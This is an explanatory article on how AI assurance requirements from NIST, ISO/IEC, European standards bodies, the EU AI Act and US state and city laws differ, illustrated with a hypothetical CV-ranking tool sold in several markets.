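# Inconsistent requirements for AI assurance from standards bodies and regulators

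## AI assurance and the bodies that set requirements for it

AI assurance means showing, through tests, documents and checks, that an artificial intelligence system meets stated requirements. Several kinds of body set these requirements. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish voluntary standards. European standards bodies write standards to support the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law. Regulators of industries such as medicine and banking also set their own rules. A firm that sells one system in several markets may have to meet all of these requirements, which differ from one body to another.

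For a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, assurance work yields test results, documents and an outside judgement. Test results measure how the system behaves. One measure used for hiring software is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software puts forward 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The documents provide the context needed to interpret such a number, including which data the firm used, which harms it foresaw, what it did about them and how much residual risk (the risk left after protective measures) it accepts. For the outside judgement, someone who did not build the system reads the results and documents and decides whether they are good enough. Some regimes let the firm make that judgement itself.

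In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) say that a firm should build an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim about the system to a test report or a process record. An assessor should be able to follow the links without the firm's help. This is harder for AI because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want "reproducible" to mean that a measured property stays stable under controlled variation, not that every output is identical. A test result then depends on a document that states how much variation is acceptable. In practice, firms often have some of these elements without the others. A firm can hold a certificate without ever having computed an impact ratio, and it can publish an excellent test report that no outsider has checked.

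### Who sets the requirements

The main American document is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which covers the design, development, deployment and evaluation of AI systems. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of national AI policies, describes it as voluntary and non-binding. Voluntary documents can still have legal effects. A legislature can name one in a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from liability if it followed a named framework or standard. Regulators can also start to judge firms against one, which KPMG (2026) thinks may happen with NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and a revision is in progress.

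ISO and IEC do their AI work in a joint committee, SC 42. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, counted 44 published SC 42 standards in July 2026 and 48 more in development. They range from terminology (ISO/IEC 22989) to the robustness of neural networks (the 24029 series). They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, matters most for assurance because a firm can be certified against it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the companies that audit and certify those firms.

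The European counterpart of SC 42 is JTC 21, which two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. In the same July 2026 count, it had 18 published standards and 35 in development. JTC 21 adopts international standards where they suit Europe, but writes its own where EU law requires something else. Its own standards matter most here because the European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

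That law is the AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council published in July 2024. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026, partly because the standards were late. Most of the Act's obligations concern high-risk AI systems, which are systems in categories for which the Act sets requirements on risk, data, testing, documentation and oversight. A system can fall into one of these categories because of its use, such as hiring, or because it forms part of a product that EU safety law already covers. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops a system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name, and the deployer, who uses it. In the hiring example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

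Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the law. Sometimes the provider does this check itself, and in other cases it must be done by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU state. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, point out that the mark had never before indicated compliance with fundamental rights. They doubt that it can, because whether a system has violated someone's rights depends on context and is for a judge to decide.

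Sector regulators are often the first of these bodies a firm deals with, since they may already supervise it. A medical-device regulator can keep a product off the market, and a bank supervisor can examine how a bank uses its models. Sector regulators issue binding rules and also guidance, which has less formal force, though a firm that ignores it can expect to have to explain why to the regulator. Their responsibilities overlap with those of the general AI authorities. Bisconti and Galisai warn that unless the two kinds of regulator cooperate, each may assume the other is handling a particular control.

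### Requirements on the organisation and on the product

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its processes. The auditor checks whether the organisation has procedures for handling AI and follows them. The certificate applies to the organisation, not to any of its products. A product requirement, by contrast, applies to each AI system, which must meet it before being sold or used. A company that sells hiring software could follow all its procedures and still release a version that fails a product requirement on accuracy.

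The AI Act sets requirements for both the AI system and the firm that provides it. Its rules on data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness concern the system. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, which is a set of documented procedures for keeping its products in line with requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 seems to cover much the same subject, and the European Commission considered using it but asked for a new European standard instead, which became EN 18286. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission reported "foundational differences" between the management system in ISO/IEC 42001 and the one the Act requires, both in the concept of risk and in what the systems are for.

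Product requirements in older fields often set a numerical limit. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) gives the example of lead in food. A laboratory tests a representative sample, and the food passes if its lead content is below a set number of parts per million. Someone who knows no toxicology can apply that rule. Article 9 of the AI Act instead requires somebody to judge the residual risk acceptable, and a standard would have to specify to whom it must be acceptable. Pouget and colleagues think the AI standards are unlikely to contain numerical limits, because the field is too diverse and nobody has decades of experience with stable types of product.

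Bisconti and Galisai reach much the same view from an engineering perspective. A miss rate that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in a medical diagnosis tool, so a general AI standard can specify testing methods but has to leave thresholds to sector-specific standards. If that is right, an assessor under the AI Act will often be checking how well a firm reached a judgement, and process and product requirements are less distinct in AI than in food safety.

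### How a European standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard can give a firm something that no NIST or ISO document gives by itself, the presumption of conformity. This is the legal effect by which following a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers. The presumption is rebuttable, so an authority can still show that the product breaks the law, but the burden of proof has moved to the authority. The route to it has six steps, as Pouget and colleagues lay them out:

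1. **Request.** The Commission asks the standards organisations to cover named parts of a law by a certain date. For the AI Act it asked in May 2023 and amended the request in June 2025. The request covers ten areas, among them risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** Experts from the national standards bodies write the text in JTC 21's working groups. CEN and CENELEC do not pay them, and confidentiality rules cover the discussions.
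3. **Enquiry.** The national bodies vote and comment on a complete draft. Their comments may conflict, and the experts then compromise, reject some of them or drop the disputed material. Dropping it can leave the standard covering less than the Commission requested.
4. **Formal vote.** The national bodies accept or reject the revised text.
5. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for a fee.
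6. **Assessment and citation.** The Commission compares the standard with the request and with the law. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

A harmonised standard has legal effect only once it is cited. Smith writes in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards organisations could in theory adopt a text that was "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong", and it would still be a harmonised standard. If a cited standard makes another document indispensable to one of its requirements, following that document becomes part of the route to the presumption of conformity. This is one way for an ISO/IEC standard to acquire legal effect in Europe. The drafters deliberately kept such references out of EN 18286 so that firms could choose their own technical methods.

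EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to be both adopted and cited. Publication is easily mistaken for legal effect, which begins only when a standard is cited. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. On 23 July, the British national standards body announced in BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) that the standard provided "presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", but it was not cited until 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The presumption also covers only the quality management requirements that the standard addresses, not the whole Act. The other requested standards were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

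Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. A provider may instead use an ISO standard, a sector standard or its own specification, but must then show how that choice meets the law. Gornet and Maxwell consider this freedom rather theoretical, because the alternatives take so much more time and money that a firm that wants to stay competitive will follow the harmonised standard. Providers of certain high-risk systems have a further incentive, because applying harmonised standards lets them assess their own products, which would otherwise need a third-party assessment.

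Much therefore depends on the Commission's assessment. For the AI Act, the Commission is using its own staff instead of the outside consultants it has hired for other laws. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. They used a checklist agreed between CEN-CENELEC and the Commission. Its criteria include wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, tests that others can reproduce, and requirements that concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the firm. The last criterion is hard for any quality management standard to meet, but the Commission still cited EN 18286. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the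 reference.

Critics have focused on the earlier steps. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission answered that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, and pointed to a questionnaire within JTC 21 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That is some evidence against the charge of dominance, but a head count does not show who writes the text. In November 2026 the Ombudsman sided at least partly with the critics, judging by the title of its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

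The voting stage is meanwhile getting shorter. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that, as an exceptional measure, the delayed AI standards can skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with experts addressing the comments in the next version. From early 2027, under CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, European standards in general will go straight to publication after a positive enquiry unless the committee has made technical changes. Skipping the vote should bring the missing AI standards sooner, but it also removes a point at which a national body could vote against them, which makes the Commission's final check more important.

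### Contradictions, differences and gaps

So many bodies set requirements for AI assurance that the requirements were bound to diverge. When two bodies' requirements differ, a firm's options depend on whether one course of action would satisfy both.

- A **contradiction** exists when no single action satisfies both. To invent a case: one rule orders the hiring-software firm to keep applicants' records for five years, and another orders it to delete the same records after one.
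- A **difference in strictness or measure** exists when the bodies want different amounts or kinds of evidence, but one action, perhaps a larger one, can satisfy both. If one regulator wants a bias test every year and another wants it every two years, a yearly test will do for both.
- A **gap** exists when one body has a requirement and another is silent. The AI Act puts obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any harmonised standard for them.

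The Commission's verdict on ISO/IEC 42001 is better described as a difference in measure than as a contradiction, because a firm can meet both definitions of risk with one risk process or with two run side by side, although this costs money. When requirements truly contradict each other, a firm can't meet both, however much it spends, unless it builds separate versions for separate markets. Only the rule-setters can remove the contradiction. Gaps cost firms nothing, so firms have little reason to complain about them.

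Inconsistent or missing requirements also allow compliance gaming, in which firms meet the letter of a requirement, or choose among requirements, without delivering the intended safety. For example, a firm that can choose its own measure of bias can pick one on which its software does well.

### The view that the frameworks complement each other

On a common view, many of the supposed conflicts are not real, because the frameworks are different kinds of thing. The AI Act is a law that sets the required result, and NIST's framework is a method for achieving it. ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate that a firm can use to show customers that it works in an orderly way. A firm can use the method to comply with the law and get the certificate in the process. On this view, the differences in vocabulary are a nuisance that a crosswalk, a table matching the clauses of one framework to those of another,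 can handle.

The European Commission presents harmonised standards as a complement to the international ISO frameworks and says it prefers to rely on international standards where they match the law. Agreements between the European and international standards organisations are meant to prevent duplicate work. Gornet and Maxwell reported in 2024 that almost 33% of CEN's publications came from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC. Bisconti and Galisai find that existing management-system standards and risk frameworks contain many of the processes the AI Act calls for. They propose that European standards import those clauses wherever possible and add new text only where EU law has no counterpart elsewhere.

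For AI, though, the European side has held back on the most important points. The Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that JTC 21 declined to develop two of the key standards for the Act jointly with ISO/IEC. Neither decision refutes the view that the frameworks are complementary, since a firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has presumably built a good part of what Article 17 requires, and the Commission grants that the standard helps to set up a management system. But that view combines the plainly true claim that the frameworks have different purposes with the claim that evidence gathered for one will therefore count under another, which does not follow. A firm relies on the second claim when it hands the risk analysis from its ISO audit to an assessor under the AI Act.

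## Working out which requirements apply and what counts as proof

Before a firm can reuse evidence from one regime in another, it has to know which requirements apply to its system and what each authority accepts as proof. To find out, the firm first lists the markets where people use the system and what they use it for, then classifies the system under each market's law. Next, it sorts the requirements into those it must meet, those that bring a legal advantage if it meets them, and those that are purely voluntary. Finally, it records what counts as proof of meeting each one.

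The firm that sells hiring software is the example from here on. Its online tool reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and ranks them for the recruiter. The tool runs on a large language model that the firm licenses from another company. Employers use the tool in the EU, New York City, Colorado and Texas.

### Listing markets and uses

The list needs to cover applicants as well as customers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's new law on automated decisions, protects job applicants who live in Colorado. If a Denver resident applies to a Chicago employer that also does business in Colorado, the law covers the employer's hiring tool. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. The EU's AI Act covers foreign providers that sell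 into the EU or whose systems produce output for use there. Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies depends mostly on where the job is.

The firm also has to ask what its customers do with the tool, because the legal position may vary with use even when the software is the same. One employer might interview the top 20 applicants in the ranking, while another might switch the scores off and use the tool only to copy names, dates and qualifications into a database.

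### Classifying the tool in each market

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product laws listed in Annex I require an outside body to assess that product. Under Article 6(2), AI is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the CV tool is high-risk. The classification depends on the purpose for which the provider sells the tool, so it applies even if an employer ignores the scores.

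Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must be limited to performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of work that a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people cannot qualify. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do a job, so scoring applicants counts as profiling. The CV tool is therefore high-risk, even if the firm gives it only a minor role.

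If the firm sold the database feature as a separate product, that product would probably be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The firm would still have to document its reasoning for the exemption before the sale, show it to the authorities on request, and register the product in an EU database. The EU's Digital Omnibus shortened the registration form for exempt systems but kept the duty to register them.

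Colorado's new law has similar exemptions for tools that only summarise, organise or translate information for a human reader. It covers a tool whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. New York City sets a higher threshold, covering a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. If an employer gives equal weight to the tool's score, a written test and an interview, the tool is high-risk in the EU and covered in Colorado, but New York City's law does not apply, so the employer does not have to commission a bias audit.

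Texas's act bans a few purposes rather than sorting systems by risk. Unlawful discrimination is one of them, but only where the firm intends to discriminate. Unequal results are not enough on their own to prove intent, so an impact ratio of 0.75 would not by itself be a violation. The act's definition of a consumer also leaves out people acting "in a commercial or employment context", so its consumer protections don't cover job applicants. The act shares much of its vocabulary with Colorado's earlier 2024 law, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls the scope and obligations "drastically different". A crosswalk that matches terms such as "developer" and "deployer" is therefore likely to mislead here.

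### When the EU requirements start

The European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems as follows.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the Annex I laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

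The Omnibus cites the late standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities as reasons for the delay. Compliance guides from before July 2026 still give the original dates.

The Omnibus also clarified that the requirements apply to a system first sold before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For physical products, this exemption covers later units of the same type and model if one unit was sold before that date. If the firm has sold its CV tool since 2025, it could keep selling the unchanged version after December 2027 without a conformity assessment. The exemption may not last long for a product that runs on a language model, because replacing the model could well count as a significant change. If a system is intended for public authorities, the provider and the authority must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

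In the firm's markets, the Texas act and New York City's law already apply. Colorado's law will apply from 1 January 2027 and the EU's from December 2027.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The provider of the CV tool does its own assessment. Article 43(2) requires an internal procedure for Annex III uses other than biometrics. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and the technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale match that documentation. An authority may ask for the documentation later, but nobody outside the firm has to read it before the tool goes on sale.

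Notified bodies assess only biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance, and a provider can assess even these itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements. The firm could not add a feature that reads applicants' emotions in video interviews, even though the Omnibus lists emotion recognition among the biometric systems that notified bodies assess. The Act has prohibited emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, except for medical and safety uses, and the Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment.

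The EU requires far more evidence about a hiring tool than New York City does, but it lets the seller assess that evidence. New York City requires only one kind of calculation, which an independent auditor must do. A CE mark therefore doesn't give an employer evidence that anyone outside the seller has tested the tool for bias, and the New York audit doesn't cover the rest of the seller's risk management.

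Who supervises the tool after sale depends on who made the model. If the same company or corporate group developed both the language model and the hiring tool, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over the provider. The firm in the example licenses its model from an unrelated company, so a national authority supervises the firm. The firm also needs a written agreement with the model's supplier specifying what information and technical access the supplier will provide, because the provider of a high-risk system is responsible for the whole system.

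### Products that already fall under a safety law

No specific product-safety law covers the CV tool, but such laws do cover many high-risk systems. Annex I of the AI Act lists these laws in two parts, and where a manufacturer finds its requirements depends on which part lists the law for its product.

The AI Act applies alongside the product laws in Section A, which include those on toys, lifts and medical devices. For example, if a lift's door control uses machine learning to detect people in the doorway, Article 8(2) lets the manufacturer add the tests and documents that the AI Act requires to the file it already keeps under the lift rules. Article 17(3) allows the same for quality management. Article 17(4) goes further for banks and other financial institutions. A bank that builds its own CV tool meets most of the quality management requirements by complying with the governance rules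 of financial law, but it still needs the AI Act's procedures for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

The lift then goes through a single conformity assessment, which follows the procedure in the lift law and includes the AI requirements. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the official text, contains the revised rule, Article 43(3). The rule also applies when a product is on the Annex III list, such as a medical device that decides which emergency patients to treat first. Notified bodies that already assess products under a Section A law may assess the AI in them too, provided their existing notification covered certain AI Act criteria. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

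Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. Article 43(3) of the AI Act keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also followed harmonised standards, or technical specifications adopted by the Commission, for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. No manufacturer can currently meet this condition, because the only AI Act standard cited so far, EN 18286, concerns Article 17. Yet under the same paragraph, high-risk AI in a product does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. The two provisions are consistent only if the missing standards arrive before August 2028.

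Manufacturers under Section A do not yet have a final list of requirements either. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and in those cases it may limit the AI Act's requirements. By 1 August 2027 it must also publish guidance on how manufacturers can combine the risk and quality procedures of the two laws. It must also request standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and a product law jointly. If these measures work, they will remove a good deal of duplicated testing, but a lift manufacturer planning its assurance work in 2026 can only guess how much.

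Section B includes cars, trains and aircraft. The AI Act's requirements apply to these products only once the Commission writes them into the rules for each sector.

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so a manufacturer of industrial robots now has to look to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements to that regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk, data, oversight, quality management and incident reporting, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are machinery standards for AI, a manufacturer that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards gets a presumption of conformity with the machinery requirements. This is one of the few places where EU law explicitly allows proof made for one regime to count in another.

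Aviation was already in Section B. The original AI Act obliged the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when making aviation rules under certain articles, but left out other articles under which it makes such rules. The Omnibus extended the duty to seven more articles. "Take into account" is weaker than the wording for machinery, where the Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The aviation clauses also set no deadline. An assessor of AI in an aircraft therefore can't assume that the aviation rules will ever contain a counterpart to each AI Act requirement.

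### Safe harbours in Colorado and Texas

American states have instead tried to give voluntary documents legal effect through safe harbours. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A firm that broke the rules could defend itself if it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or an internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework, so a certificate alone would not have been enough.

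The firm had the burden of proof, and the defence applied only in cases brought by the state's attorney general, so it would not have affected a rejected applicant's suit under ordinary discrimination law. NIST does not certify anyone and its framework has no pass mark, so a court would have had to decide what "in compliance" meant. The act also referred to the latest version of the framework. The White House has ordered the removal of the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, which would have changed the terms of a Colorado defence in discrimination cases without any vote in Colorado.

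None of this took effect. The state first moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The AI company xAI challenged the act, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Of two law firms that discuss the change, Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new regime as lighter, and Holland & Knight (2026) attributes the change to months of legal and political pressure. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay the new act beyond its start date of 1 January 2027.

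The new act mentions neither NIST nor ISO, and it has dropped the duty of reasonable care and the safe harbour that went with it. It mostly requires the firm and employers to disclose information. The firm must give employers a statement of the tool's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations, and instructions for human review. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a tool. CFO Dive reports that if the tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain its role, and the applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The firm and the employer must both keep records for at least three years. Hospitals and insurers are exempt from much of the act, but not when they hire staff.

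One of these documents, the statement of intended use, does protect the firm. In a discrimination case over a decision that the tool influenced, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is not liable under the act for uses that it did not intend, advertise or agree to. A precise statement is therefore worth more to the firm in Colorado than an ISO certificate. The firm can't shift its remaining liability to its customers by contract, because the act voids clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination.

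The attorney general has to adopt rules by the day the act takes effect, but in late October they were still a draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that firms had been offered only an informal promise to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The Chamber lobbies for business, but its complaint is valid because the promise would not bind the attorney general later. Until 2030, the act itself usually requires the attorney general to give firms 60 days to cure a violation that can be cured.

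Texas's act, which has applied since 1 January 2026, includes a safe harbour. According to *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker, a firm is not liable if it discovers a violation through feedback or testing or by following state guidelines, or if it has substantially complied with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework. The profile supplements NIST's main framework and covers the risks of systems such as chatbots. The clause is awkwardly worded, and a court might decide that following the framework protects a firm only when its own internal review has found the violation. A cautious firm would want records of both its compliance with the framework and its internal reviews.

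The Texas Legislature (2025) overrode all AI regulations made by cities and counties, so Houston could not copy New York City's audit law.

Federal policy could upset the state laws too. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, covered a later administration proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Colorado had already repealed the ban by then. An executive order can't cancel a state statute; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Colorado kept drafting its rules through October. For now the firm has to plan for the state laws as they stand.

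### Recording what each market accepts as proof

Once the classification is done, the firm can sort its requirements. The AI Act, Colorado's act, the Texas prohibitions and New York City's audit rule are binding, each from its own start date, and general discrimination law is binding everywhere. The standards and frameworks are harder to sort because their legal standing differs between markets.

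| Evidence the firm holds | EU | New York City | Colorado from 2027 | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with EN 18286 | Presumption of conformity for the quality management requirements it covers | No legal effect | No legal effect | Might count as a recognised framework |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Useful preparation, but no presumption | No legal effect | No legal effect | Probably counts as a recognised framework |
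| Records of following NIST's Generative AI Profile | Useful preparation, but no presumption | No legal effect | No legal effect | Named in the safe harbour |
| Independent audit with impact ratios | Can support the firm's own assessment | Required before an employer uses a covered tool | Not required, but may be evidence in a discrimination case | Can support a defence if it uncovers a violation that the firm did not intend to hide |
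| Statement of intended uses and limits | Required | Not required | Required, and limits the firm's liability | Not required |

No row in the table gives the firm the same protection in all four markets. EN 18286 has the strongest legal effect of any document in the table, but only in the EU. The firm can use NIST's profile to defeat a claim by the Texas attorney general, but the profile has no legal effect in Colorado. The requirements use different measures but don't contradict each other, since the firm can produce all five kinds of evidence for one tool. But a sales team that calls the tool "certified" or "NIST-compliant" tells the customer very little about its legal position.

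A document with "no legal effect" can still be useful. The work behind an ISO certificate may well make the tool better, and a judge may find it persuasive that a firm looked for bias before anyone complained. Lawyers can use such evidence in argument almost anywhere, but they can't treat it as a presumption or a defence where the law does not provide one.

For each document, the firm should therefore record the law that gives it effect, the version that law refers to, and the party against whom it can be used. The EU presumption helps against a market authority that questions the firm's quality management, and the Texas defence helps against the attorney general. Neither helps against an applicant who claims that an employer rejected her because of her sex. The firm should also record dates. A firm that sought ISO/IEC 42001 certification in early 2026 to prepare for the Colorado defence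 lost that reason on 14 May, when the governor signed the new act, although neither the certificate nor the software had changed.

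## Setting up risk and quality management

Most of the evidence a firm can show an authority rests on a risk analysis and a set of procedures for keeping the product in line with the rules. The firm that sells the CV tool would like to do each of these once and use the results everywhere. This is difficult because the ISO standards on AI define risk by how uncertainty could affect the organisation's own goals, while the European standards, like the AI Act, define it by how the product could harm people.

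### Four definitions of risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general guideline on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation doing the analysis, and an effect is any departure from what it expects, in either direction. If a firm expects 50 new customers this year, the chance of winning 80 and the chance of winning only 20 both count as risks. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risk, adopts this definition and the ISO 31000 process, and adds material specific to AI, such as a list of common sources of risk.

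NIST's framework measures risk by combining the likelihood of an event with the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. Part of its wording comes from ISO 31000. It sorts harms into harm to people, harm to organisations and harm to ecosystems (which include supply chains and the natural environment), so a firm that follows it should at least have considered more than its own losses. It doesn't provide a way to weigh one kind of harm against another.

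Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which excludes potential benefits. The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, builds on this definition. The version released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It includes damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure when that damage can affect people in one of those ways. Under its scope clause, the document is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations".

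| Document | What risk means | Can risk be good? | Whose loss counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | Effect of uncertainty on objectives | Yes | The organisation's, and other people's where its objectives include them |
| NIST's framework | Likelihood of an event combined with the size of its consequences | Yes | People, organisations and ecosystems |
| AI Act and draft prEN 18228 | Probability of harm combined with its severity | No | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights are at stake |

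ISO and IEC use nearly the same harm-based definition in Guide 51, their instructions for people who write safety standards, so it isn't a European invention. prEN 18228 takes its definition of risk management from a related ISO/IEC guide for medical devices, and its definition of the "risk management file", the set of records the process produces, from the medical-device standard EN ISO 14971. ISO has therefore long had two traditions, one for running organisations and one for making products safe. Its AI committee, SC 42, mostly followed the organisational tradition, but the EU needed the product-safety one because it had decided to regulate AI as a product.

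### The firm's loss and the people harmed

An invented example shows how far apart the two kinds of analysis can be. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for jobs through the CV tool in a year and that it wrongly causes the rejection of 2% of them, which is 200 people. Most never find out why they were rejected. Suppose 1% of the 200, or two people, bring a claim, and each claim costs the firm €20,000. The firm's expected loss is

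10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × €20,000 = €40,000.

A software company with a few million euros in sales may reasonably call that a low risk. In an analysis of harm to people, the entry is the 200 qualified applicants who lost a chance at a job, and the €40,000 doesn't appear.

The choice of measure also affects what the firm does next. Imagine that it is considering three remedies.

| Remedy | Firm's expected loss from claims | People wrongly rejected |
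|---|---|---|
| None | €40,000 | 200 |
| Improve the model so that it makes half as many wrongful rejections | €20,000 | 100 |
| Settle complaints early, so that half as many people claim | €20,000 | 200 |
| Buy insurance that pays every claim | None, apart from the premium | 200 |

If the firm counts only its own losses, improving the model is worth the same as settling complaints early, and it probably costs more. Insurance may be the best value, and ISO 31000 lists sharing a risk through contracts or insurance as a legitimate way to treat it. Article 9 of the AI Act instead requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Insurance isn't on that list because it doesn't help the rejected applicant.

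The example leaves out fines, lost customers and bad press, which a competent risk manager using ISO 31000 would also count. A 1% chance of a €5 million fine would raise the expected loss by €50,000, to €90,000, and make improving the model more attractive. The law can therefore bring the two analyses closer together by making firms pay for the harm they do. But this works only to the extent that somebody detects the harm, and a ranking tool can lower an applicant's chances without her noticing. The two analyses are therefore likely to differ most over harms that applicants can't see.

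### Whether the ISO standards fit the AI Act

In October 2024 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, argued against relying on the ISO work in a brief for the people drafting the European standards. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says that existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects individuals. It makes the same criticism of the work on data, since under the Act a provider's checks on a dataset should respond to the risks it has identified for people, not merely support the organisation's broader aims.

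The brief makes two further arguments that don't depend on how risk is defined. The first is that the ISO documents are about organisations, so European standards also need to cover the individual system throughout its life, from the first design to updates after sale. The second is that a document containing only guidance and recommendations can't support the presumption of conformity, because a firm can't conform to a recommendation. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894, which contains only guidance, but not ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, which contains requirements.

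The JRC thought that ISO and IEC's taxonomy of AI transparency could be a solid foundation for the European work, and that European standards could build on some of their methods for robustness and on the 27000 family for information security. It objected most strongly to their work on risk management, which it said took "a very different approach" to objectives and definitions.

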